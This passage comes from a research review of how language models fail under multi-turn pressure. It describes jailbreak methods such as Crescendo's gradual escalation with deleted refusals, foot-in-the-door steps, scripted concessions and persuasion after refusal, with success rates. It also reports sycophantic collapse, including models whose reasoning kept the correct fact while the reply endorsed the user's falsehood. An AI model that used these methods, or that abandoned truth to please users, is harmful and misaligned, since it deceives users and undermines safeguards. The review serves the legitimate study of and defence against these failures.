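Llama Guard also labeled the simulated user's messages. It judged many of the early ones unsafe, but the share it judged safe generally rose, staying near or above 50% for much of the conversation beyond depths of 30 to 40. Over the same stretch, the model's replies kept getting less safe. Milder messages should have brought safer replies if each reply depended only on the latest message, so something earlier in the conversation seems to matter, perhaps the model's own concessions.

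The inference is reasonable but may be wrong. Salmani and Lewis point out that a message can look harmless and still pursue the harmful goal, for example by asking a follow-up question about something the model has already explained. The label rates how harmful a message looks on its own, which is a poor measure of how much pressure it applies.

Using the same model as both user and target also makes the results harder to interpret. Gemma's low figures could mean that it gives in easily or that it is unusually effective at playing a persistent user. The copy playing the user might also drift out of its role during a long conversation, so that the behavior of both user and target changes at once. Using a single user model for all three targets would have made the pressure more comparable.

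The results also depend on one automatic judge. If Llama Guard is more likely to wrongly flag a reply when more adversarial text precedes it, the measured decline is exaggerated. As an initial check, Salmani and Lewis compared scoring with and without the earlier conversation, but they did not use a second classifier or human reviewers. Two requests are also too few to show how common the decline is. The experiment provides strong evidence that a safe first reply is a poor predictor of whether the fiftieth will be safe, but weaker evidence about what causes the decline.

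### Gradual escalation

Salmani and Lewis's simulated user started from the harmful request, but other attacks start with a harmless question and approach the harmful request in steps. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the best-known of these, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They automated it with a limit of ten rounds. When the model refused, the program deleted the refused turn and tried another question. They ran it against GPT-4 ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. It succeeded in 56% of runs, and at least once on 49 of the tasks.

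In a three-step example with the mild goal of getting Llama 2 70B to use profanity, the model's probability of complying at the last step was 99.9%. Without the opening step, it was 17.3%. Skipping a step shortens the conversation, makes the remaining jump larger and removes one of the model's replies, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the three matters.

In a more informative test on the same example, Russinovich and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and added the model's preceding reply to the context one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose gradually with the amount of related text in the context, except where a sentence reminded the model that the subject was controversial. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. The test covered only one harmless example on an old model.

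In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) divided the escalation from a harmless question to the harmful request into a chosen number of levels. They also deleted refused turns. The attack succeeded more often with more levels, until the success rate stopped rising at 9 to 12. But the start and end points were fixed, so adding levels also made each step smaller.

They then shortened the conversations in two ways, keeping either the last few levels or the first few followed by a jump to the final request. For the same number of turns, the smooth late steps worked better than the jump. This may be because the steps were smaller, or because the model's earlier replies in the late levels left more harmful material in the conversation.

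The average harmfulness of the replies rose from 2.32 at the first level to 4.23 at the twelfth, on a scale from 1 to 5. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's safety training weakens over the conversation. But the requests were also designed to become more harmful, so the score would rise even if the model complied just as readily at every level.

The success rates of these attacks have not held up well. One attack originally succeeded on 84 to 88% of requests to GPT-4o, depending on the benchmark. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allowed several attacks the same ten interactions and counted a success only when three automatic judges agreed.

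| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 17.6% | 7.6% |

Stricter scoring explains most of the fall in foot-in-the-door's success rate. With its larger original budget, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 86.8% of the time according to its own judge and 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Requiring unanimity probably misses some successful attacks, but a gap this large casts doubt on the shape of the earlier curve, because a lenient judge can push success rates close to 100%, where any curve has to level off.

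Explicit requests can be easier for a model to resist than subtle ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants* (2026), a small audit of one prototype, tested an assistant meant to help people read without doing the reading for them. The assistant kept to that role most consistently at the end of the escalation, when the user openly asked it to replace careful reading, and slipped more often earlier, when the user only hinted at a shortcut.

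### Earlier concessions and earlier refusals

An experimenter can test the influence of the history directly by keeping the final request the same and changing what comes before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with conversations built around an assigned role in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier turns without changing their content, and when they removed some of them. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, most of all when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening.

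This is better evidence that history matters than the diverging curves of Salmani and Lewis, but it doesn't show that history causes most of the failures. Removing the history lowered the failure rate of Llama 3 8B by 25.5 points. The full method had reached 94% on the same model and benchmark, so the model apparently still failed on more than two-thirds of the requests without any history. The assigned role and the softened wording of each message presumably caused many of those failures.

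Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that the model's internal state shifts abruptly. They measured its activity along a direction associated with refusal. The value was 2.35 for the direct harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of their conversation, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third. Almost all of the drop came at the first turn, before any conversation history had accumulated. The role and softer wording made that first change large, so the measurements don't show the conversation gradually reaching a threshold.

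The evidence suggests that a concession works more because its text is in the conversation than because the model wrote it. Authorship might still matter, since people often try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and a version hardened against jailbreaks during five successful Crescendo conversations. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using this activity, then applied it to the same final reply with more or fewer of the earlier turns in the context.

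When more earlier turns were included, the classifier generally marked less of the final reply as harmful, and the largest drop usually came from adding a single turn. Presenting the whole conversation as one user message, so that the model no longer appeared as the author of its replies, gave nearly identical results. Many-shot jailbreaking likewise works with concessions the attacker invented. Hiding the earlier replies made the final one look more harmful to the classifier in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's questions probably mattered more.

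A few invented concessions can also have a large effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which scripted earlier compliance raised the share of requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse from 33% to 66%.

Jordan's own experiment reversed the usual order by starting with a large request, which the model refused, and following it with a smaller version. The smaller requests were mild, asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29% of them when asked directly and 66% after refusing the larger request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 25% to 2%. When the requests came from public benchmarks and mostly asked for usable material, such as instructions, none of the six models tested became significantly more compliant.

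A refusal in the context can therefore protect one model and weaken another, depending on the request. Jordan also found that all nine models were less likely to comply with the mild request after answering one harmless question on the same topic. Because an extra turn can strengthen refusal, the number of turns is a poor measure of adversarial pressure. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found similarly mixed effects in ordinary tasks. Neutralizing a single earlier reply could help, hurt or make no difference, and how recent the reply was did not explain the pattern.

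### Persuasion after a refusal

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested persistent persuasion that began with the harmful request itself. A simulated user asked for an essay against the scientific or historical consensus on one of six topics, from creationism to Holocaust denial. It then made a new argument each turn, as a user might when disputing a factual answer, and reframed the request if the model kept refusing. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 played both the user and the target model in every pairing, for 540 conversations of five turns. The hazards below are calculated from the published cumulative rates.

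| Turn | Conversations failed so far | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% |
| 4 and 5 | about 28% | about 1% per turn |

The hazard nearly triples at the second turn. Differences between conversations can only lower the hazard, so either the second message was more effective than the first or the exchange so far had made the model easier to persuade. The model can't have been influenced by an essay it had already written, because the hazard covers only conversations in which it had not yet written one. The user's new arguments and framings are a more likely explanation, in which case the pressure would depend on the kind of message rather than the number of turns.

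The later fall in the hazard is consistent with a mixture of easy and hard cases. By the fifth turn, 59% of the conversations about creationism had produced an essay, compared with no more than 1% of those about Holocaust denial. However, some of that resistance came from the simulated user. When Qwen played the user, it did not make the Holocaust-denial request in the first turn of any of the 29 conversations checked, so those conversations provide little evidence about the model being tested.

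Nogueira and colleagues counted a conversation as failed if the model wrote the essay at any turn, even if it later retracted or softened it. They describe such changes as common, so in at least some conversations the model wavered instead of switching once from refusing to complying. A single automatic judge scored the conversations and counted essays with disclaimers as failures. A judge with a stricter definition of failure would probably lower the failure rates most for creationism, climate denial and the flat Earth, where disclaimers were frequent.

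They expect that conversations of ten turns or more would add little, but two turns with few new failures are weak evidence for that. If conversations that had not yet failed kept failing at the average rate for turns 4 and 5, about 60% of all conversations would have failed by turn 51. If most of them would never fail, the figure would stay close to 28%. Salmani and Lewis found that replies kept getting less safe long after the fifth turn, but they tested smaller models and used a measure that includes repeated failures. Running the persuasion test for 50 turns, with refusals left in the conversation and a separate curve for each topic, would show whether the frontier models have stopped giving in.

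## Honesty under repeated disagreement

The first experiments on whether models stick to the truth under pressure challenged each answer only once. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a tester asked a question, challenged the model's answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" and checked whether the answer changed. Models often abandoned correct answers, and their accuracy fell. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested and traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

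A single challenge gives only one point on a dose-response curve. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the pressure to 25 turns.

### Twenty-five turns with a user who is wrong

In SPINE, Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who sincerely holds a false belief that no argument can change. Each turn, it reads the tested model's last reply and writes a new one-sentence argument. It picks from 24 tactics: 23 fallacies, such as appeals to tradition or pity, and plain disagreement.

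Tang and colleagues used two sets of 100 questions. One set contains false presuppositions, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. In the other, the user asks for advice while taking a stereotype about some group for granted.

Claude Sonnet 5 also judges every reply on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means the tested model holds the correct position and rejects the false one. A 2 means it makes a soft or conditional concession. A 1 means it mostly validates the user or stops defending the truth. A 0 is a collapse, where the model unconditionally asserts the user's false claim as its own. The conversation ends at the first collapse or after turn 25.

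| Model | Questions | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | False presuppositions | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | False presuppositions | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | False presuppositions | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | False presuppositions | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Stereotypes | 0% | 10% | 12% | 18% | 20% |
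| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stereotypes | 9% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Stereotypes | 30% | 46% | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stereotypes | 41% | 54% | 57% | 60% | 62% |

These cumulative rates include a few questions on which the model failed to state the correct position at turn 1, before any pressure. Each model had 2 to 8 such questions among the false presuppositions and none among the stereotypes.

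All four models held up better under repeated disagreement about stereotypes than about facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because safety training penalizes endorsing a stereotype, whereas no comparable training teaches a model to defend an ordinary fact against someone who keeps disputing it. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways, including that the models were less reliable on some of the facts to begin with.

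### Varied questions or a shared threshold

The cumulative rates also show how likely a model is to fail in a conversation where it has not yet failed. GPT-5.6 Terra had failed on 25 false presuppositions by turn 5 and on 45 by turn 10, so it failed on 20 of the remaining 75, or 27%. The table below gives this risk for each block of turns. The first block excludes failures at turn 1 and covers only four challenges.

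| Model (false presuppositions) | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

No model's risk of collapse stays near zero for many turns and then jumps, as it would if all the questions shared a late threshold. For Claude Sonnet 5, the risk falls steadily, as it would if the questions differed in difficulty and the model failed on the easy ones first. The curve for GPT-5.6 Terra is also gentle. Its slope h is about 1.1 between turns 5 and 25, a little below the 1.3 that a constant risk would give over that range. The rise from 11% to 17% at the end means little because it is based on only 5 collapses in 47 conversations and 7 in 42.

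Differences between questions can only lower the hazard over successive turns, so they can't explain why it rose for two models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hazard per turn on false presuppositions roughly doubled, from 15% over turns 2 to 5 to 32% over turns 6 to 10. GPT-5.6 Terra did not collapse on any stereotype in the first five turns but collapsed on ten in the next five. Either the earlier conversation had made these models more likely to give in, or the simulated user's arguments had improved. After turn 10, the hazard fell again for both models.

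Even where the hazard only falls, a question may not have a fixed threshold. Tang and colleagues ran each question once per model in the main experiment, so a conversation that collapsed at turn 12 might collapse at turn 4 on another run, or not at all. They reran the false presuppositions on DeepSeek V4 Pro at several temperatures, and the collapse rate at turn 25 stayed between 91% and 93%. These totals don't show whether the same questions fail at about the same turn each time, but comparing the runs question by question would.

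The judge's mistakes also add up over a long test. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound replies, it would end 22% of sound conversations by turn 25. The true error rate for GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes is probably lower, since the judge flagged none of the model's first 500 replies. A person who relabeled 100 replies from across the experiment agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The choice of judge matters in shorter tests too. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports that two judging models found a change of position in 31% and 36% of replies in the same set of debates. In SPINE, the results for Claude Sonnet 5 need extra caution because the same model played the user, the target and the judge.

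### Little warning before a collapse

Tang and colleagues found that a falling strength score, such as a drop from 4 to 3 to 2 over several turns, did not reliably predict a collapse. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro still held the correct position at full strength at turn 9 but collapsed at turn 12, when the user simply disagreed again.

Temporary weakening was too common to be a useful warning of collapse. Tang and colleagues defined an erosion event as two consecutive turns with a score of 1 or lower, or a sudden fall of at least 2 points. All 26 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 defended a fact to the end contained such an event. In 21 of them, at least one weakened reply left out the correct fact, but the model later recovered enough to avoid a collapse. Because each conversation stops at its first collapse, the experiment can't show whether models would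 have recovered from one.

A count of collapses misses some harm. In 41 of the 100 stereotype conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro advised treating people differently because of their group, and 16 of those 41 were not counted as collapses. One model's reply advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were a thief, though not to believe it.

Three of the four commercial models make some of their reasoning visible, so Tang and colleagues used another model, Claude Fable 5, to check whether the reasoning still contained the correct position when the reply collapsed. On false presuppositions, it did in 83% of the collapses they could check for each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. On stereotypes, the figures were 87% for Gemini, 84% for DeepSeek and 65% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and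 included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out.

Tang and colleagues conclude that models often choose to please the user while still representing the truth. This would also explain why a collapse can be abrupt, since the model doesn't first have to lose the correct answer. But the percentages may be somewhat too high, because the judge could use the model's reasoning to decide borderline cases. A visible decision to give in therefore made a verdict of collapse more likely.

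### The user as part of the dose

The collapse rate depends as much on the simulated user as on the number of turns. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, four prewritten follow-ups from an earlier benchmark produced a collapse rate of 20% by turn 5, compared with 50% for the adaptive user. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the user, the rate was almost as high by turn 5 (46%) but reached only 75% by turn 25, compared with 92% for the stronger user. Limiting the stronger user to four tactics lowered the rate to 33% by turn 5 and 81% by turn 25. A curve of collapse rate against turns therefore reflects the choice of simulated user as well as the model under test.

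Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The strength score fell after 44% of them, compared with 22% of plain disagreements and 20% of appeals to faulty logic. On false presuppositions, it fell after 80% of appeals to pity, in which the user says the correction makes them feel dumb or dismissed.

But the simulated user chose its tactics in response to the model's replies, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already easier to persuade. Some drops in score may also reflect a kinder tone rather than a weaker position, because a reply can fall from 4 to 3 just by rejecting the false claim less explicitly. To separate these explanations, researchers could assign the tactics at random and count collapses instead of drops.

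The definition of failure can change which kind of pushback appears more effective. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), emotional pushback was less likely than plain pushback to make a small Qwen model switch to a wrong answer. When replies that no longer committed to any answer also counted as failures, emotional pushback appeared to cause more failures than plain pushback, though that difference could be due to chance.

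### Abrupt and cumulative change

Li and colleagues analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, in conversations of up to eight turns. They kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. They then tried to change that answer with eight kinds of scripted follow-up, from open questions to rudeness and claims of expertise.

The study measured how much the conversation changed by converting each user message into a vector and comparing the vectors. An abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, but a large cumulative change over the conversation lowered it. In a second statistical model, a large cumulative change was associated with conversations that lasted 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the language model.

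Li and colleagues describe an abrupt change as a sudden shift of subject that destabilizes the model, but the follow-ups all try to make the model change the same answer. An abrupt change may often mean that the user has switched to another kind of challenge, and some kinds may simply be more persuasive.

The protective effect of cumulative change is more doubtful, because conversations that are harder to break last longer and so accumulate more change. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' report that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change failed after a median of 4.2 turns, while low-risk conversations typically lasted nearly eight turns or more.

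They also built a warning system from these measurements. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead, and gave false alarms in 19% of those that did not fail. This seems to conflict with SPINE, where weakening gave little warning. But the system could also use which model was answering and how hard the question was, so it may have identified fragile conversations from the start instead of detecting that a collapse was near.

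### Repeating one unchanged message

Every turn in SPINE adds a new argument, so its results don't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the arguments. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested repetition alone in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*. They gave GPT-4o multiple-choice questions about medical cases, kept the 216 cases it diagnosed correctly, and repeated one unchanged message for ten turns.

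| Repeated message | Changed its answer at least once | Average number of changes | Wrong after turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 0.89 | 13.4% |
| "I am a physician" | 9.7% | 0.28 | 6.9% |
| Claim to be a senior specialist | 8.3% | 0.31 | 6.0% |
| Other physicians agree with the user | 15.7% | 0.30 | 13.9% |
| A specific wrong answer | 16.0% | 0.17 | 15.9% |

The averages include conversations in which GPT-4o never changed its answer. In those where it did, the model changed its answer about four times if the user simply disagreed, and it was correct again at the end of roughly two-fifths of these conversations. If the user instead proposed a specific wrong answer, the model usually changed its answer only once and almost never went back.

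The first change came, on average, between rounds 4 and 6. A constant risk of change in each round would give the same result, although Zhu and colleagues take the timing to mean that continued pressure gradually weakens a correct decision. If each repetition had a 2.5% chance of changing the answer, about 22% of conversations would change within ten rounds, and the first change in those conversations would come at about round 5 on average. The measured average for bare disagreement was 4.6, so the timing doesn't show that the model became weaker with repetition.

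Other experiments suggest that repetition alone has little effect. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had kept when asked again, and continued asking. By turn 10, the model had corrected three of them. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, found that repeated pressure isn't always stronger than pressure in a single turn. Grok 4.2's reasoning was sycophantic in 37% of cases under single-turn pressure and 11% under multi-turn pressure.

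The rise in SPINE therefore probably comes more from the new arguments than from the number of turns. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different models and questions. Running both the adaptive user and a user who repeats one sentence on the same questions for 25 turns would test it directly.

### Naming a wrong answer and merely challenging

Tran also separated the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the answer the user proposes. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user challenged it without offering an alternative, it abandoned 71 of those 119 answers and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. When the user stated a wrong answer without saying that the model was mistaken, it abandoned 77 of the correct answers. When the user stated the right answer in the same way, it corrected 57 of the wrong ones. Disagreement alone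 made the model change its answers, and a proposed answer also influenced what it changed them to.

A user's stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" may work through different parts of the network. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a set of early attention heads in three small open models that carry an opinion the user has stated. Disabling them removed much of the sycophancy and left accuracy mostly intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer and promoted a revised one.

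Models that resist one kind of pressure do not necessarily resist another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models with about 760,000 short replays. In each, the model had already given a verdict and the user added one line. The study measured the effect of that line by comparing the replay with an otherwise identical one without it.

In tests on 240 short moral stories, a model's tendency to change its verdict when the user asserted the opposite one was almost unrelated to its tendency to change when the user only disputed the verdict. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its verdict by 38 percentage points, while a hedged challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same two lines raised the rate by 13 and 22 points. Which of the two models scores as more sycophantic therefore depends on which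 line the tester uses. These results measure the effect of a single push, not of repeated ones.

### Answers near the decision boundary

Huang and Zhang also measured how consistent each model's verdicts were before any pressure, by asking it about each story 21 times. A story on which the answers split evenly lies on the model's decision boundary. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger near the boundary than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. The opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changing its verdict by 25.5 points across all stories, but by 92 points on the ten nearest the boundary.

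This could explain why thresholds differ between questions in a test like SPINE. Suppose each push adds 2 to the log-odds of a wrong answer. If the chance of a wrong answer starts at 50%, one push raises it to 88%. If it starts at 1%, one push raises it only to 7%, and it takes two more equal pushes to pass 50%. The model would then give in sooner on questions it is less sure about, even though every push had the same effect on the log-odds. Tang and colleagues could test this by asking each question many times before applying any pressure, then checking whether the model abandons its less consistent answers first.

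Initial certainty does not fully prevent a model from changing its answer. On stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had always given the same verdict, an opposing opinion still raised its rate of changing that verdict by 17.5 points. Because such stories made up most of the set, they contributed about half the total effect for the three models that opinions swayed most. On factual questions, Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that a small Qwen model abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability.

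### Yielding and justified revision

A model that never changed its mind could get a perfect score on SPINE, because the simulated user is always wrong. Olmo 3 7B Base, a small model without chat training, came close to doing so, often getting stuck repeating the same reply. It collapsed on only 8% of the stereotype questions, fewer than any commercial model, and Tang and colleagues rightly refuse to count this as resistance. SYCON Bench, an earlier five-turn benchmark, has the same gap. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes it for never giving the model a valid reason to change its position, which makes a model that ignores good arguments look as reliable as one that resists bad ones.

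Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, draw the distinction this way:

- Unsupported yielding means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees without giving new information.
- Rational updating means correcting a wrong answer when someone supplies relevant evidence.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to judge whether a model's change in belief is warranted. The model should change its belief only as far as the new information justifies, given its initial confidence and how informative the source is. Sycophancy then means giving the user's view too much weight, though giving it no weight would also be a mistake.

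Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, yielding fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which the model corrected its errors when shown evidence fell by about 50 points. Training on both skills together worked better but still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 8B, the model that yielded least before training, yielded more on all four datasets after it was trained against pressure.

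Yielding is also easy to confuse with reconsidering. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, in the same words and without evidence. The results for Qwen3 4B depended on how much it could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%. The larger limit gave the model room to work through the question again.

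Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right in the first place. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The change is positive only when a is below c/(c + k), which is about 76% for Qwen3 4B with long replies. A model that was right 95% of the time and had the same c and k would lose almost 11 percentage points of accuracy. Even a modest tendency to yield lowers accuracy more as models improve, because they have fewer errors left to correct.

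Other experiments found much less self-correction. Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned about 42% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. According to *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the ratio between the two rates falls as models grow, and the rates are equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tran's 7-billion-parameter model still abandoned right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones, but it was answering trivia questions in short phrases. Room to reason probably helps more when a model can work out an answer than when it has to remember a fact.

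Models also differ in how they change their answers. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user asserted the opposite answer, Haiku gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Users sometimes supply false evidence. Zhu and colleagues had an unnamed clinician give GPT-4o either a valid explanation for the right diagnosis or an invented one for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o corrected 94% of its errors after valid explanations and abandoned 31% of its correct answers after invented ones. It did better than chance at telling good explanations from bad, but a model that updates on evidence will remain vulnerable to well-fabricated evidence.

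A long test could include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and plot two curves for each model. The first curve, the share of correct answers the model gives up, should stay low as unsupported pressure increases. The second, the share of errors it corrects, should rise quickly as the evidence improves. If training lowers both curves, the model has become more stubborn rather than more honest, because it also corrects fewer of its errors when users give it good evidence.

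## Stronger persuasion at a fixed number of messages

A tester can count demonstrations, attempts and turns, but persuasion has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether a claim of expertise is twice as strong as an appeal to pity. Most experiments therefore compare kinds of appeal. This gives a failure rate for each kind but doesn't show how the rate changes as persuasion gets stronger.

A few studies vary something close to persuasive strength. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), prompts that cited several authorities for a claim produced more sycophancy than prompts that cited one, in all five models tested. For Qwen3, the rates were 71 to 77% with several authorities and 57 to 63% with one. But moving the claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end also raised the rate, even though no words were added. *Challenging the Evaluator*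 (2025) reports that more detailed reasoning in a user's objection persuaded models incrementally more, whether or not the objection was correct, though casual assertiveness sometimes worked better. More detailed reasoning also gives a model more apparent evidence to evaluate, so this result doesn't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of evidence.

### Statements that people rated for strength

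For *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) wrote short statements telling the model to change its answer to a particular alternative. The statements differ only in one clause. In those that claim expertise, for example, the clause ranges from working in the field to being one of its recognized authorities. Four people who did not know the study's design rated how much pressure each statement puts on the recipient. The raters agreed closely, and their average ratings ranged from 2.25 for the mildest disagreement to 6.5. The team used these ratings to sort the statements of each kind into three tiers of strength.

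For each of seven models, Basta and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered the same way four times in a row, up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. The simulated user pushed a wrong answer on the first set and the right answer on the second, in the same words. More forceful wording is not evidence of which answer is correct, so a model that judged each question on its merits would respond the same way to every tier.

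For a random quarter of the questions, the user sent a single message from one tier. These conversations isolate strength, because the number of messages never changes. The effect of stronger wording depended on the model:

- Ministral 3 14B conceded more often.
- GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded less often.
- DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and the two smaller Ministral 3 models showed no clear trend.

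For Ministral 3 14B, each extra point of rated strength multiplied the odds of conceding by about 1.3. The mildest and strongest claims of expertise are 2.5 points apart, so if the model conceded to the mildest 50% of the time, it would concede to the strongest about 66% of the time. For GPT-6 Luna, each extra point roughly halved the odds, so the same change in wording would lower the rate from 50% to about 16%.

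None of this suggests a sudden collapse at some level of strength, but the experiment was not well suited to finding one. Basta and colleagues fitted one slope per model and did not publish the rate at each tier, so a jump between two tiers would look like a steady rise. A flat result can also mean that even the weakest statement was enough to make the model give in. In conversations of up to three pushes, Llama abandoned at least 96% of its correct answers under every kind of pressure, so stronger wording could hardly have raised the rate.

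The rise for Ministral 3 14B came mainly from statements that cite a textbook. In the weakest of these, the user says only that the book discusses the topic, while in the strongest the user says that it settles the point, so the claim itself changes as well as its forcefulness. The fall for the GPT-6 models isn't clearly good either. They conceded far more often when the user was right, so the fall probably mostly reflects a growing reluctance to accept valid corrections that sound pushy.

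In other conversations, the user moved up through the three tiers, one per turn. The chance of conceding was nearly always highest at the first push, and it was never higher at the third than at the first. The questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first, so this doesn't show that strong statements are less persuasive than mild ones.

### The kind of claim mattered more than its force

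Results varied much more between kinds of pressure than within them. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer within three turns. In the neutral condition, the user only asked the model to double-check.

| Model | Neutral | Disagreement | Claimed expertise | Cited textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 55% | 82% | 97% |
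| Ministral 3 14B | 11% | 53% | 75% | 78% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 56% | 66% | 81% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 74% | 62% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

On average, human raters scored the pressure each message would put on a person at 5.4 for claims of expertise, 5.2 for citations and 4.0 for plain disagreement. Citations nevertheless moved six of the seven models more than claims of expertise did, so pressure on a person may be the wrong scale for a language model.

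When the user was wrong, the cited textbooks did not exist, and when the user was right, they were real. To measure whether models could tell a correction from a manipulation, Basta and colleagues used a formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), H is the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, F is the share in which it concedes to a user who is wrong, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the model concedes equally often in both cases. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna conceded to 61% of correct users and 7% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. Ministral 3 14B conceded to 90% of correct users and 75% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. When users cited a textbook, DeepSeek conceded slightly more often to wrong users than to correct ones.

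Instructing models to change an answer only after re-checking it or seeing evidence mostly made them yield less, whether the user was right or wrong. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%.

### Seven principles of persuasion

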